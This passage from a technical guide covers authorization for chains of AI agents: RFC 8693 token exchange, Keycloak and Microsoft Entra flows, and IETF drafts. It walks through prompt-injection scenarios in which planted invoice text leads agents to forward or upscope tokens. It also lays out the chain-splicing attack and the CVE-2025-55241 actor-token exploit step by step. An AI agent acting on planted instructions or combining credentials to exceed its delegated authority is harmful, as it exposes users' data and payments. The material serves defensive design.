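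The model lists operations and destinations separately, so a grant allows every listed operation at every listed destination, as with scopes and services. An agent that needs different operations at different destinations should therefore have a separate grant for each destination. A parent must also hold every permission its descendants will need. In the table, the assistant has permission to read from the invoice store only so that it can pass that permission on. Grants in the model have no expiry time, though Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a deployment could add one.

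### Who writes the root grant

Ana typed only a sentence, and something had to turn it into the first column of the table. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an instruction like "triage these tickets" states a goal but omits the details a machine can check: the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time allowed, and how far the agent may delegate.

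In DelegateGuard, a component called the trusted adapter fills this gap. "Trusted" means that nothing later in the chain corrects its mistakes. The prototype uses a fixed template for each kind of task. For real deployments, Tran-Truong and colleagues propose combining user confirmation with organizational policy, and they set five requirements. Data sources, not models, attach the labels. Each kind of task has a schema listing the least it needs. A user or an organizational rule must confirm any new external destination. The adapter keeps a signed log of its grants, and it refuses anything nobody has specified.

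When the adapter grants too much authority, the enforcement point still allows everything the grant covers. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, adding one external destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through. Wei and Xiong describe a subtler case, in which a user approves both Alice and Bob as possible recipients of a summary. A planted instruction to send Bob a copy then succeeds without exceeding the grant, because the user left the choice of recipient open.

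An adapter that grants too little authority blocks legitimate work. In the same tests, omitting the "transmit" operation blocked every legitimate task. Granting too little is safer than granting too much, and people notice it at once, whereas an excessive grant can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. But frequent refusals also weaken security. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

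The two language models that Noyan tested made too many errors to write the root grant, because nothing later corrects it. The test used 100 workplace tasks, each with a list of the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. RoBERTa-large, a small model that Noyan had trained on 500 similar tasks, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model working from six examples, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings tested. Stronger models may well do better.

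A model in this position also reads text, and Noyan warns that it will grant too much authority if someone has tampered with the task description. It is therefore safest to run the model on Ana's own sentence, before any agent has opened an invoice. At later hops, the subtask description comes from an agent that may already have read planted text. But a mistaken estimate of what the subtask needs does less harm there, because the new grant still cannot exceed the authority the previous hop held.

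Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary by user. Five predict the permissions from context without asking the user to specify any, and six let users write them in ordinary language. None of the 21 fully combines low effort for the user, formally grounded rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgment. The five commercial agents they examined, from Anthropic and OpenAI, tended toward either frequent requests for approval or an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

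For a routine job like Ana's, a template is the better choice. The company writes it once, and Ana only picks the supplier. For unfamiliar tasks, a model's prediction makes more sense, as long as it stays within the agent's ceiling and a person confirms any payment or new external destination.

### When an agent needs more than the user has

Sometimes the overlap excludes access that a legitimate task needs. Suppose Ana asks whether her department's remaining budget covers the supplier's total. The budget file includes salaries, which Ana may not see. An agent limited to her rights cannot answer, even though the question is reasonable for an accounts clerk. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its statistics file.

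**A separate grant to the agent.** The company can give a budget agent its own permission to read the file. Microsoft calls this app-only access and considers it appropriate when the data an application needs cannot be tied to a single user, or when the application should run without a signed-in user. It suits frequent, predictable work because nobody has to wait for approval. It also creates a new deputy, because the agent now has authority from two sources, as the compiler did. The agent must not use its own grant on something just because Ana's request names it. In DelegateGuard's terms, the permission should be a second root grant with its own purpose and destinations, not a child of Ana's. Ibrahim and Li would rule this option out, since they require agents to act only under a user's delegation. That requirement makes every action traceable to a person, but it excludes background jobs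 that belong to no particular user.

**A person can give a new approval.** Ana doesn't have the authority to approve the access herself, so the request has to go to someone who does, such as the head of the department. Ibrahim and Li also allow for approval by a group, such as any two of three managers. Surapani and colleagues recommend human approval for high-risk actions such as payments and deletions. They want the prompt to show the exact operation and its details, the kinds of data involved, the material that influenced the request, and the authority already delegated. The approver should be able to allow the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. A person can judge circumstances that no template covers, but approval takes time, and people who receive too many requests begin to approve them mechanically. This option therefore fits rare and serious cases better than a question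 Ana asks every week.

**The budget system can offer a function that returns only an aggregate**, in this case a yes or no. The function reads the salaries, but Ana and her agents never receive them, and the authority in her chain does not grow. The function is still a deputy, but it is much harder to confuse because ordinary code does not follow instructions it finds in a file.

Even a yes-or-no answer can leak the budget. If the caller supplies the amount, Ana or a hijacked agent can ask about 500,000 euros, then 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Twenty questions are enough to find a budget of up to a million euros to the nearest euro. Anyone who knows the department's other costs can then work out what it spends on salaries. Surapani and colleagues compare this leak to an old database problem, in which a series of permitted queries reveals a protected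 record, and they find no settled solution for agents. The budget function can at least take the total directly from the invoice store, so that callers cannot choose the amount, and limit how often anyone may ask. With those precautions, it is the best of the three options for Ana's question, but it works only because someone could foresee the question and write a function for it.

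## Exchanging the token at each hop with RFC 8693

The limits for each hop only work if they reach the service that checks the request, so they usually go in a token. An agent normally cannot edit a token, because the authorization server has signed it. Under RFC 8693 (Jones et al.), the agent instead sends the server its current token and asks for a new one suited to its next call. Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, has officially supported the standard since version 26.2 (Graziano, 2025, *Standard Token Exchange is now officially supported in Keycloak 26.2*).

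This example reuses Ana's request with two changes. The invoice agent now calls the invoice store itself, which removes one exchange. Ana also wants any duplicate invoices marked, which requires the "write" scope. She signed in at 09:00, and her token has all four scopes and lasts until 10:00.

### One exchange, parameter by parameter

At 09:20, the assistant needs a token to send to the invoice agent. Its request to the authorization server contains these parameters:

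| Parameter | Value in the assistant's request | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange | Yes |
| subject_token | Ana's token | Yes |
| subject_token_type | Access token | Yes |
| actor_token | The assistant's own token | No |
| actor_token_type | Access token | Only with an actor token |
| audience | invoice-agent | No |
| scope | read write | No |
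| requested_token_type | Access token | No |

The grant type identifies the request as a token exchange. The subject token shows whom the request is for, and the actor token shows who will act for them. The request must state each token's type because a server may accept several kinds, including tokens from other issuers.

The "audience" parameter takes a name for the target that the assistant and the server both know. The assistant could instead use the "resource" parameter, which takes the target's web address. This suits a program that knows where it will send the token but not what the company calls the service. A request can list several targets, but it then asks for every listed scope at every target, so requesting a token for one target at a time is safer.

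An agent should also state the scope it wants. According to Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, a request without a scope gets the default scopes an administrator has set for the requesting program. A request with a scope also gets the defaults, unless the choice of audience filters them out. An agent that asks only for "read" may therefore receive more, so administrators should keep the defaults few.

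Along with these parameters, the assistant proves its own identity, for example with a secret or a certificate. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. If it agrees, the response contains:

- **access_token:** the new token, which can be of another kind despite the parameter's name
- **issued_token_type:** the kind of token it is
- **token_type:** how to use it, usually "Bearer"
- **expires_in:** its lifetime in seconds, which the standard recommends including
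- **scope:** the permissions granted, which the server may leave out only if they match the request
- **refresh_token:** occasionally, a credential for getting further access tokens later

Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue a refresh token in most exchanges. A refresh token suits work that, unlike Ana's request, must continue after the original credential has expired, such as an overnight job. If the server will not issue a token for the requested target, it should return the error "invalid_target".

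### Two exchanges in a row

A token's named fields are its claims. After the first exchange, the decoded claims of the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "read write",
  "exp": 1796117100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant"
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 09:25, five minutes after the exchange. The subject is still Ana, but the exchange cut the scopes from four to two and changed the audience from three services to one agent.

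The assistant sends this token to the invoice agent with its request. At 09:21, the invoice agent is ready to read the invoices and makes an exchange of its own. It uses the token it has just received as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token, and asks for "read" at the invoice store:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "scope": "read",
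  "exp": 1796116920,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

This token expires at 09:22. The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, so the invoice agent now comes first and the assistant is nested inside. If the reader agent were back in the chain, a third exchange would add another level of nesting.

Suppose the invoice agent follows the planted text and sends this token to the payments service. The service should refuse it because it has the wrong audience and lacks the "pay" scope. But an exchange does not invalidate the old token. The invoice agent still holds its earlier token, which has the "write" scope, and planted text could lead it to exchange that token again. The second exchange therefore limits what the invoice store, or someone who steals a token from it, could do with Ana's authority. The invoice agent's own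 limits depend on the token it received from the assistant and on the exchanges the server allows.

### Impersonation and delegation

Impersonation, unlike delegation, hides the agent from the receiving service. It doesn't necessarily grant broader authority, since RFC 8693 lets the server issuing the token restrict its scope and lifetime or limit it to a single use.

Under RFC 8693, a request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, because it identifies only the subject. The new token has the same subject as the old one and no "act" claim. Sending an actor token does not guarantee delegation, because the server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both parties. A deployer can check by decoding a test token and looking for the "act" claim.

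The server usually knows which program made the request, but it may not know which agent acted, because several agents may share one registered program. For this reason, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that would standardize how tokens represent agents, lets a server name an actor without an actor token only if it has other grounds, such as a consent record or a policy rule.

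The choice makes a large difference to the invoice store's log. The same read could appear in these ways:

| What the invoice agent presents | Subject | Actors | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's original token | ana | None | "ana read invoices" |
| Token from exchanges without an actor token | ana | None | "ana read invoices" |
| Token from exchanges with an actor token | ana | invoice-agent, before it assistant | "invoice-agent read invoices for ana, earlier actor assistant" |
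| The invoice agent's own token | invoice-agent | None | "invoice-agent read invoices" |

The first two entries are identical, although the exchanged token may permit much less. Keycloak describes handing over the user's own token as effectively impersonation. If the agent did something harmful, both entries would make Ana look responsible. A token may have a "client_id" claim, which identifies the program that requested it. Under impersonation, an investigator could use this claim as a clue, but could not tell from it which agent acted if several share the program. In the last case, the agent acts on its own behalf and the log does not mention Ana.

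### Naming who may act

A server also needs some basis for deciding whether an agent may act for Ana at all. The "may_act" claim can provide it. Ana's original token could include:

```json
"may_act": {
  "sub": "assistant"
}
```

When the assistant presents Ana's token with its own actor token, the server can check that the actor token matches the agent named in the "may_act" claim of Ana's token. If another agent gets hold of Ana's token, that agent's actor token will not match and the server can refuse. The "may_act" claim gives permission in advance, while "act" records who is acting. The standard does not require tokens to include "may_act" or servers to check it.

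Keycloak uses the "may_act" claim in a preview feature for delegation, which is off by default. Each time Ana logs in, she must approve a particular agent on a consent screen. An administrator must also have permitted that agent to act for her. Otherwise, the login still succeeds, but the token lacks the claim and the later exchange fails. At the exchange, Keycloak compares the claim with both the agent's token and the program making the request.

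The exchange produces a token with the scopes and audience configured for the agent, regardless of those in Ana's token. This enforces the agent's ceiling but not the limit from the previous hop.

The feature also appears to work for only one hop. The assistant's exchange produces a token with an "act" claim but no "may_act" claim. The invoice agent would be unable to exchange that token, because a delegated exchange requires "may_act" and Keycloak's ordinary exchange rejects any token that contains "act".

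In a longer chain, each token must name the next actor. Ana cannot name these actors when she signs in if the assistant chooses its helpers during the task. The server could instead add "may_act" when it issues each token, because by then the assistant has specified where the token is going.

### Which actors count

RFC 8693 requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The nested "act" claims identify earlier actors for information only. The invoice store may therefore refuse Ana's request because it comes from the invoice agent, but not because it passed through the assistant.

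The earlier entries are weaker evidence. McGuinness points out that a server that copies them into a new token does not authenticate the agents they name again. Only the signature of the server that issued the latest token supports those entries.

But under this rule, a store that follows the standard cannot reject a request for having the assistant among its earlier actors, even if the company finds out that an attacker controls the assistant. Instead, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens for those requests. McGuinness's draft would let the authorization server consider earlier actors, under its own policy, when it decides whether to issue a token.

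The list can also mislead when nothing has gone wrong. Binula, who was implementing the standard, described an example on the OAuth mailing list in which an agent received an exchanged token and exchanged it again, as it might to change the audience or drop a scope. The new token listed the agent twice, with one entry nested inside the other. If Ana's invoice agent first dropped "write" and then made a separate exchange for the invoice store, the list of actors would be "invoice-agent, invoice-agent, assistant". An auditor might conclude that the invoice agent had passed the job to another copy of itself.

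Binula asked whether servers should keep or merge such entries, which the standard doesn't specify. The extra entry doesn't affect access, since only the current actor counts, but it distorts the audit record and uses up part of any limit on the chain's length. McGuinness proposes that a server may leave the list unchanged if the new actor is the same as the current one. Both the identifier and the issuer that gives it meaning must match. The server must not drop earlier actors, and it must refuse the exchange if the list would exceed its maximum length. The draft lets each company decide what to do when an agent reappears after a different one has acted.

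McGuinness's proposal is sensible, but the April 2026 version was an individual draft due to expire on November 1, so servers may well handle repeats differently. Whatever a server does, the company should log each exchange at the authorization server. It can then see from the log that one agent made two exchanges, even if the token contains only one entry.

### What the standard leaves to the deployer

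RFC 8693 defines the messages and a few token claims, but leaves trust between the parties and the security of the tokens to whoever deploys it. Curity, which makes an authorization server, therefore warns deployers in *OAuth Token Exchange Flow* to take extra care not to give away privileges.

RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one, which is its most important omission for a chain of agents. It only suggests limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce the potential for abuse. Curity lists "upscoping", which means exchanging a token for one with more scopes or audiences, among the ordinary uses of the standard. By default, Keycloak also lets a program request scopes and audiences that the old token did not have.

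In Ana's chain, this could undo the assistant's narrowing. Planted text could lead the invoice agent to present its "read write" token to Keycloak and ask for a token with the "pay" scope for the payments service. If an administrator had made that scope available to the invoice agent for some other job, Keycloak could grant it, because Ana is allowed to make payments. Administrators who use Keycloak to narrow authority along a chain should turn on the "downscope-assertion-grant-enforcer" policy, which prevents this by limiting the new token's scopes to those in the old one.

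Audiences need a different rule because they have to change at every hop. The assistant's token was only for the invoice agent, and the next one has to be for the invoice store. An authorization server that allowed only the old audiences would block the chain, so it needs its own list of the services each agent may call, ideally for each kind of task.

The new token can also expire later than the old one, by about 50 minutes in the standard's example of impersonation. If every exchange grants a full new lifetime, an agent can keep extending a task's authority by exchanging each token before it expires. A server can prevent this by never setting the new expiry later than the old one, as in Ana's example, where successive tokens expire at 10:00, 09:25 and 09:22.

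Expiry matters even more because revoking a token does not necessarily revoke the tokens issued in exchange for it. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the tokens, and it allows deployments to pass revocations on but does not require it. Keycloak does not revoke an access token when the access token it came from is revoked, because tracking every such chain would add considerable overhead, so it recommends short lifetimes instead. When an exchange has produced a refresh token, Keycloak does try to revoke everything that followed from it.

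If an administrator revokes Ana's original token at 09:21:10, the invoice store's token can still work for 50 seconds, and the invoice agent's for almost four minutes. During those minutes the invoice agent may also be able to obtain more tokens, but none will last beyond 09:25 if the server caps the expiry.

The deployer also decides whether a program must prove its identity before an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. Keycloak requires the check. It also requires the old token's audience to include the program making the request, unless Keycloak issued the token to that program. The assistant could therefore exchange Ana's token, and the invoice agent could exchange the token addressed to it, but another agent that intercepted either token could not.

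RFC 8693 does not require the server to confirm that the subject token and the actor token come from the same task, which allows an attack known as chain splicing.

Keycloak accepts a sender-constrained token for exchange only from the program it issued the token to. If the assistant's new token were tied to the assistant's key, the invoice agent could not exchange it, so a chain on Keycloak seems to need bearer tokens between agents. McGuinness proposes that the server check the next agent's key during the exchange and tie the new token to that key, without requiring proof of the old key.

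### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Products use the phrase "on behalf of" for different flows. Another authorization server, authentik, uses it for an RFC 8693 exchange with an actor token. Microsoft uses it for its own flow in Entra, its identity service. Microsoft's flow works much like part of RFC 8693 but is not a standard, as damienbod (2025) explains in *ASP.NET Core delegated Microsoft OBO access token management (Entra only)*.

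In Microsoft's flow, an application sends a user's token to a service in the middle, which exchanges it for a token to call another service. The requests differ from RFC 8693 in several ways:

| | RFC 8693 | Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow |
|---|---|---|
| Grant type | Token exchange | JWT bearer |
| Parameter for the old token | subject_token | assertion |
| Extra marker | None | requested_token_use, set to "on_behalf_of" |
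| Identity of the party in the middle | Actor token, if any | The service's own login credentials |
| Target | audience or resource | Part of the scope value |
| Audience of the old token | No general rule | Must be the service making the request |
| Subject | A user or a program | Users only |

A program written for one of these flows must be changed to work with the other. Microsoft's flow is stricter about the old token's audience, which prevents a service from exchanging a token meant for a different service. But it works only for users, so it does not suit a chain that begins with a scheduled job. Microsoft directs such jobs to obtain their own tokens.

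The service in the middle has no screen on which to ask Ana for consent, so either she must approve both applications when she signs in or an administrator must approve them for the company. The ".default" scope requests consent for all the permissions configured for an application at once. This saves Ana repeated prompts, but she approves every permission the application might need, not just those needed for the current task. Microsoft also lets a service preauthorize particular applications, which then receive permissions without asking the user.

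Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* adapts this to AI agents. A company registers an "agent identity blueprint", a parent from which it creates individual agent identities. An exchange for Ana's invoice agent would work as follows:

1. Ana signs in to an application, which sends her token to the blueprint.
2. The blueprint uses its own credential to get a second token, which identifies the invoice agent.
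3. The invoice agent sends Entra both tokens and asks for access to the invoice store.
4. Entra checks that Ana's token was meant for the blueprint, and that the second token belongs to the blueprint and identifies this agent.
5. Entra issues a token for the invoice store.

The second token serves much the same purpose as an actor token, although the agent submits it as a login credential. Entra can therefore link the user's token to the agent more firmly than a bare RFC 8693 request would. However, users cannot interactively consent to an individual agent. An administrator approves permissions for the blueprint, and its agents inherit them. A company that wants different permissions for the invoice and payments agents should therefore give them different blueprints.

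The resulting token identifies both Ana and the agent to the invoice store. Microsoft puts the user in the "oid" claim and the agent in "azp" or "appid", and the value 11 in the "xms_act_fct" claim marks the actor as an agent. By the standard's definitions this is delegation, even though the token has no "act" claim. Another claim can identify the parent application, which is the blueprint, not the previous agent in the chain. Microsoft's documented claims include no list of earlier actors, so the store's log would record "invoice-agent for ana" and omit the assistant. An investigator would have to combine this entry with the sign-in logs and the agents' own records to reconstruct the whole route.

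### Tying the user's consent to a named agent

RFC 8693 begins after somebody already has a token for Ana. It does not specify how the first agent gets that token or how Ana approves the agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft written for AI agents, tried to fill this gap. Their design changes the ordinary OAuth login so that Ana's approval applies to one agent:

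1. The assistant gives its identifier to the client, which is the application Ana is using.
2. The client tries to reach the service, which refuses because the token is missing, invalid or insufficient.
3. The client sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, with the assistant's identifier in a new parameter called "requested_actor".
4. Ana signs in and approves the request. The server returns a short-lived code, usable once, that it has tied to Ana, the client and the assistant.
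5. The client sends the code back with an actor token belonging to the assistant.
6. The server checks that the actor token identifies the agent Ana approved, and issues an access token.

The new token has Ana as the subject and the assistant in the "act" claim, and it can identify the client separately. The server rejects the request if a different agent supplies the actor token in step 5. The client must also prove that it began the login, so an attacker cannot use an intercepted code by itself.

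The draft is less strict about consent than its purpose suggests. The server "may" display a consent screen, and the screen "should" identify the agent, but neither is required. The draft also does not specify how an agent gets its actor token, although Senarath and Dissanayaka acknowledge that the security of the flow depends heavily on this. Ana's approval covers only the first agent, so when the assistant hands the job to the invoice agent, the next token has to come from an exchange like those above.

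Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised the draft on August 25, 2025, and it expired on February 26, 2026. Its status page lists it as an individual submission without a publication stream, so it never became a standard and developers can't count on servers supporting it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft from July by engineers at companies including Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several hops.

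For a single hop, Keycloak's preview feature already does something similar with "may_act".

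## Tying the hops together so a chain cannot be forged

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya wrote to the OAuth working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, about an attack called chain splicing. Chhaya's write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how a compromised agent can combine genuine tokens from two tasks when the server does not check that the subject token and the actor token come from the same task. The server then signs a token for a handover that never happened.

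### How a splice works

Suppose an attacker controls Ana's assistant. Elsewhere in the company, the finance manager, Ben, has a task running in which a treasury agent hands work to a payments agent. The assistant still has the token it obtained at 09:20 for the invoice agent:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "read write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant"
  }
}
```

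The assistant also needs a credential that identifies the payments agent. It might find one in a shared log or cache. If the attacker controls the payments agent too, that agent can sign in and hand over the token it receives.

1. The assistant requests an exchange, with Ana's token as the subject token and the payments agent's credential as the actor token.
2. The server checks each one and finds both genuine.
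3. The server issues a new token for the invoice store, with the payments agent as the current actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "scope": "read write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The server's signature is valid, so the invoice store has no reason to reject the token, even though the payments agent has only worked on Ben's task.

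Chhaya lists five conditions that must all hold for the attack to work:

1. The system uses nested "act" claims to record several hops.
2. An attacker controls or coerces at least one agent that takes part in several chains.
3. That agent can present a subject token from one chain with an actor credential from another.
4. The server does not check that the two belong together.
5. Some service uses the recorded chain for more than plain logging, for example to assign blame in an audit or to decide what to allow.

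Chhaya derived the attack from the text of the standard, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini, and does not report trying it on a running server. How easily an attacker can meet the third condition depends on who makes the exchange. In Chhaya's example, the agent that hands over a task presents the next agent's credential as part of its normal work, whereas each agent in Ana's chain makes its own exchange with its own credential. A server that expects this can refuse any request where the program logging in is not the actor. The assistant would then need the payments agent's login as well as a copy of its token. This check cannot distinguish agents that share one registered program.

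The write-up also describes an easier way for a compromised agent to get an actor credential, which is to sign in as itself. That credential identifies the compromised agent, so the agent cannot use it to pose as a different one.

### What the attacker gains

A splice can affect access even though RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only. The false entry is the current actor, and the standard lets services base access decisions on the current actor. The fifth condition is therefore too narrow, because a service that ignores the history completely can still be wrong about who is acting. The usual objection is that a false history should not affect access. Chhaya answers it less directly, arguing that companies use the history anyway in audits, compliance reports and rules about how many hops a request may take.

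The assistant already held a token for Ana's data, however, so the splice gives the attacker no new access if the server only narrows scopes and the invoice store checks only Ana's rights. The log will still record the payments agent as the source of whatever the assistant does.

The attacker gains access when the actor's identity adds authority. Suppose the invoice store lets only the payments agent mark invoices as paid. The store would refuse the assistant, but it would accept the spliced token, which has the "write" scope and names the payments agent as the actor. A server that sets the new token's scopes according to the actor, as Keycloak's preview feature does, could grant the attacker even more access. Keycloak's "may_act" check should stop the splice, though.

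Chhaya's three scenarios differ on this point:

- **A hospital.** An oncologist's notes agent appears to hand work to an agent that writes radiology reports. The compromised notes agent could already read the oncology records, so the splice mainly falsifies the log.
- **A shared storage service.** One customer's agent appears to hand work to another customer's agent, which can then read the first customer's files. The first agent could have copied those files anyway.
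- **Software deployment.** A build agent appears to hand a routine release to an agent that can change live systems and normally acts only after extra approvals. This is serious if the server or the service grants permissions according to the actor. If the server only narrows, a token for the test environment cannot become one for live systems.

A server policy on who may act for whom would stop some splices. If the payments agent may act only for Ben's team, the server refuses to combine it with Ana's token. But Ana also makes payments, so the policy may well allow the payments agent to act for her. The server would then issue the token, although the agent has no part in this task. Agents that serve many users are the most exposed. McGuinness's actor profile leaves the policy to each deployment but recommends that services check the subject and the current actor together before granting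 sensitive access.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), which proposes putting one checkpoint in front of a company's tools, describes nested "act" claims as a complete and cryptographically bound trail. Splicing is a counterexample, because the signature proves that the server wrote the list of actors, but not that each actor received the task from the one before.

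### Matching the audience to the actor

Ayesha Dissanayaka, co-author of the draft on tying consent to a named agent, agreed in a reply to Chhaya that the standard has a gap. But she objected to any remedy that needs the whole chain in advance. An agent often finds out which helpers it needs only while it works. Listing every possible actor would make tokens very large and stop the system from substituting another trusted agent when one fails.

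Dissanayaka suggested a check that needs no such list, which is to require the audience of the subject token to match the subject of the actor token. In Ana's chain, the 09:20 token has the audience "invoice-agent", so an exchange passes with the invoice agent's credential and fails with the payments agent's.

The rule also has to work for the first exchange. Ana's sign-in token lists three services as its audience but not the assistant, so a strict server would refuse the assistant's request. The assistant should therefore be the token's only audience. *A Gateway Architecture* reports that the most common misconfiguration is checking the user's first token against the gateway's audience instead of the agent's own identifier.

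Chhaya supported the match but found several ways around it:

- **A new audience.** The compromised assistant can ask the server for a token addressed to the payments agent. If the server agrees, the match succeeds. Chhaya considers this the most worrying case.
- **Several audiences.** A token for three agents lets any of the three pass.
- **No audience.** The claim is optional in this type of token, and without it the server has nothing to compare.
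- **Many copies of one agent.** The token may be for "agent-x-service" while the copy at work is called "agent-x-instance-47". The server needs a list of which copies belong to which service.
- **Refresh tokens.** An agent can use one to get new access tokens without presenting the subject and actor tokens again.

To prevent the first of these, the server has to decide, before it issues a token for the handover, whether the assistant may pass Ana's task to the payments agent. Dissanayaka had proposed such a step, in which the server would consult a policy, such as a list of highly trusted agents, or ask the user for approval. Because the decision comes when the assistant asks for a helper, nobody has to predict the chain. Chhaya recommends combining this step with the match and giving each token a single audience. Every hop then requires a call to the server, which takes time, and all handovers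 stop if the server goes down.

Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at AWS, preferred guidance to new requirements. He argued that each authorization server must judge the risk of an exchange itself, and that a compulsory record of actors would also disclose their past dealings with each other. Chhaya accepted this for the complex cases, but replied that developers can only weigh a risk they know about. Chhaya added that, as far as he or she knew, no mainstream server checks the integrity of a chain. In the end, Chhaya mainly asked for the specifications to name the attacks. All three thought such text belonged in Dissanayaka's draft, but the draft had just expired.

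### Microsoft's actor tokens

Chhaya cited CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, as a real-world precedent. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) classifies it as improper authentication and rates its severity at 10 out of 10. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema recounts how he found it.

Some Microsoft services, such as the mail service Exchange, used "actor tokens" to act for users at other services. Entra signed the actor token, which identified Exchange and one customer organization, called a tenant. Exchange then wrote an outer token that identified the user, and placed the actor token inside it. The outer token was unsigned, so anyone with an actor token could impersonate any user in the tenant, at the service the token was for, until it expired after 24 hours.

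While preparing conference talks, Mollema changed the tenant in the outer token to a different one and sent it to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra. He expected a refusal. The error message said only that the user did not exist there, and when he supplied the number of a real user, he got the data. An attack would have worked like this:

1. The attacker obtains an actor token in a tenant of their own.
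2. They look up the victim tenant's identifier, which is public.
3. They find the internal number of any user there. Entra assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing one took minutes to hours.
4. They write an outer token for that user and list the tenant's administrators with their numbers.
5. They write another for a Global Admin, the most powerful role, and take control of the tenant.

Mollema tried the steps only in his own test tenants. Reading data left no log in the victim's tenant. Making changes usually left an entry that combined the administrator's username with the display name of Exchange, a combination defenders could search for.

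Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack that the company had changed the faulty validation code, found no evidence of abuse and sped up its work to retire the old protocol. Customers did not have to do anything, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*. In *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*, published a week before Mollema's report, Kannan (2025) described the company's effort to remove such access between its own applications. Mollema complains that Microsoft has not disclosed how many services still use actor tokens.

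The flaw resembles splicing in one respect. The attacker combined a genuine actor credential from one setting with a user from another, and the service did not check that they belonged together. Otherwise the two attacks differ:

| | Splicing | CVE-2025-55241 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the user | A genuine token | An unsigned statement that the attacker wrote |
| Who fails to compare the two parts | Authorization server | Resource server |
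| Signature on the combined token | Valid | None |
| Users the attacker can act for | Those whose tokens it holds | Anyone in almost any tenant |

Lombardo pointed out that a signature check on the outer token would have prevented the Entra attack. It would not prevent a splice, where every signature is valid. Chhaya conceded that the connection between the two was weaker than the original message had suggested. The case is therefore poor evidence that attackers use splicing, but it is a reason for anyone who accepts an actor and a subject together to check which organization each belongs to. McGuinness's profile makes this check easier by requiring an issuer beside every actor's identifier.

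### Lists and ledgers

A server can also enforce "may_act". If that claim in Ana's 09:20 token permits only the invoice agent, the server refuses the payments agent. Under McGuinness's profile, the server never copies the claim into the next token, so it has to decide again at each hop. But the claim shows only that an actor is permitted, not that its credential comes from this task. If the claim also permits the payments agent for some other reason, the splice succeeds.

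Chhaya's write-up also recommends that the server keep a ledger of handovers and compare each chain with it. The entries need to come from somewhere other than the token exchange, because if the server adds an entry whenever it issues a token, it will record the splice as a genuine handover. The write-up's proposal to register a hash of each chain has the same weakness. A ledger works better if the software that assigns subtasks adds each entry, such as "assistant to invoice agent, for Ana's task", before either agent requests a token, and if the agents cannot write to the ledger themselves.

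Two further suggestions in the write-up are only partial checks. A limit of three to five hops reduces the opportunities for splicing, but it would not stop the splice in Ana's chain, which has only two actors. A check for scopes that widen along the chain will miss a splice that keeps them the same.

### The delegation_chain draft

In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the delegation record in the token, so checking it doesn't require access to a ledger. Their draft keeps the "act" claim and adds a "delegation_chain" claim, with one signed record for each handover between agents. They see three gaps in "act": it omits the limits set at each hop, it lacks evidence from the delegating agent, and it provides no way to pause and ask the user.

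For the handover from Ana's assistant to the invoice agent, the record could contain:

| Field | Value in Ana's chain | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Address that leads to the assistant's public key | Yes |
| delegatee_id | The same for the invoice agent | Yes |
| delegation_timestamp | 09:20 | Yes |
| scope | read write | No |
| delegated_policy | A machine-readable rule, such as "supplier 417 only" | No |
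| operation_summary | "Total unpaid invoices and mark duplicates" | No |
| root_evidence_ref | Reference to Ana's original consent | Only for the first delegation, if the system keeps structured evidence |
| delegator_signature | The assistant's signature | Recommended |
| as_signature | The authorization server's signature | Yes |

Both signatures cover all the other fields present. Before signing, the server must confirm that the assistant's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than the assistant's, and that the invoice agent is genuine and active. It can also pause the exchange and send Ana to a page where she approves or refuses the handover. The draft recommends this when an agent is new to the user, the operation is risky, or the task goes to another organization. A company can skip the step for handovers Ana has approved in advance.

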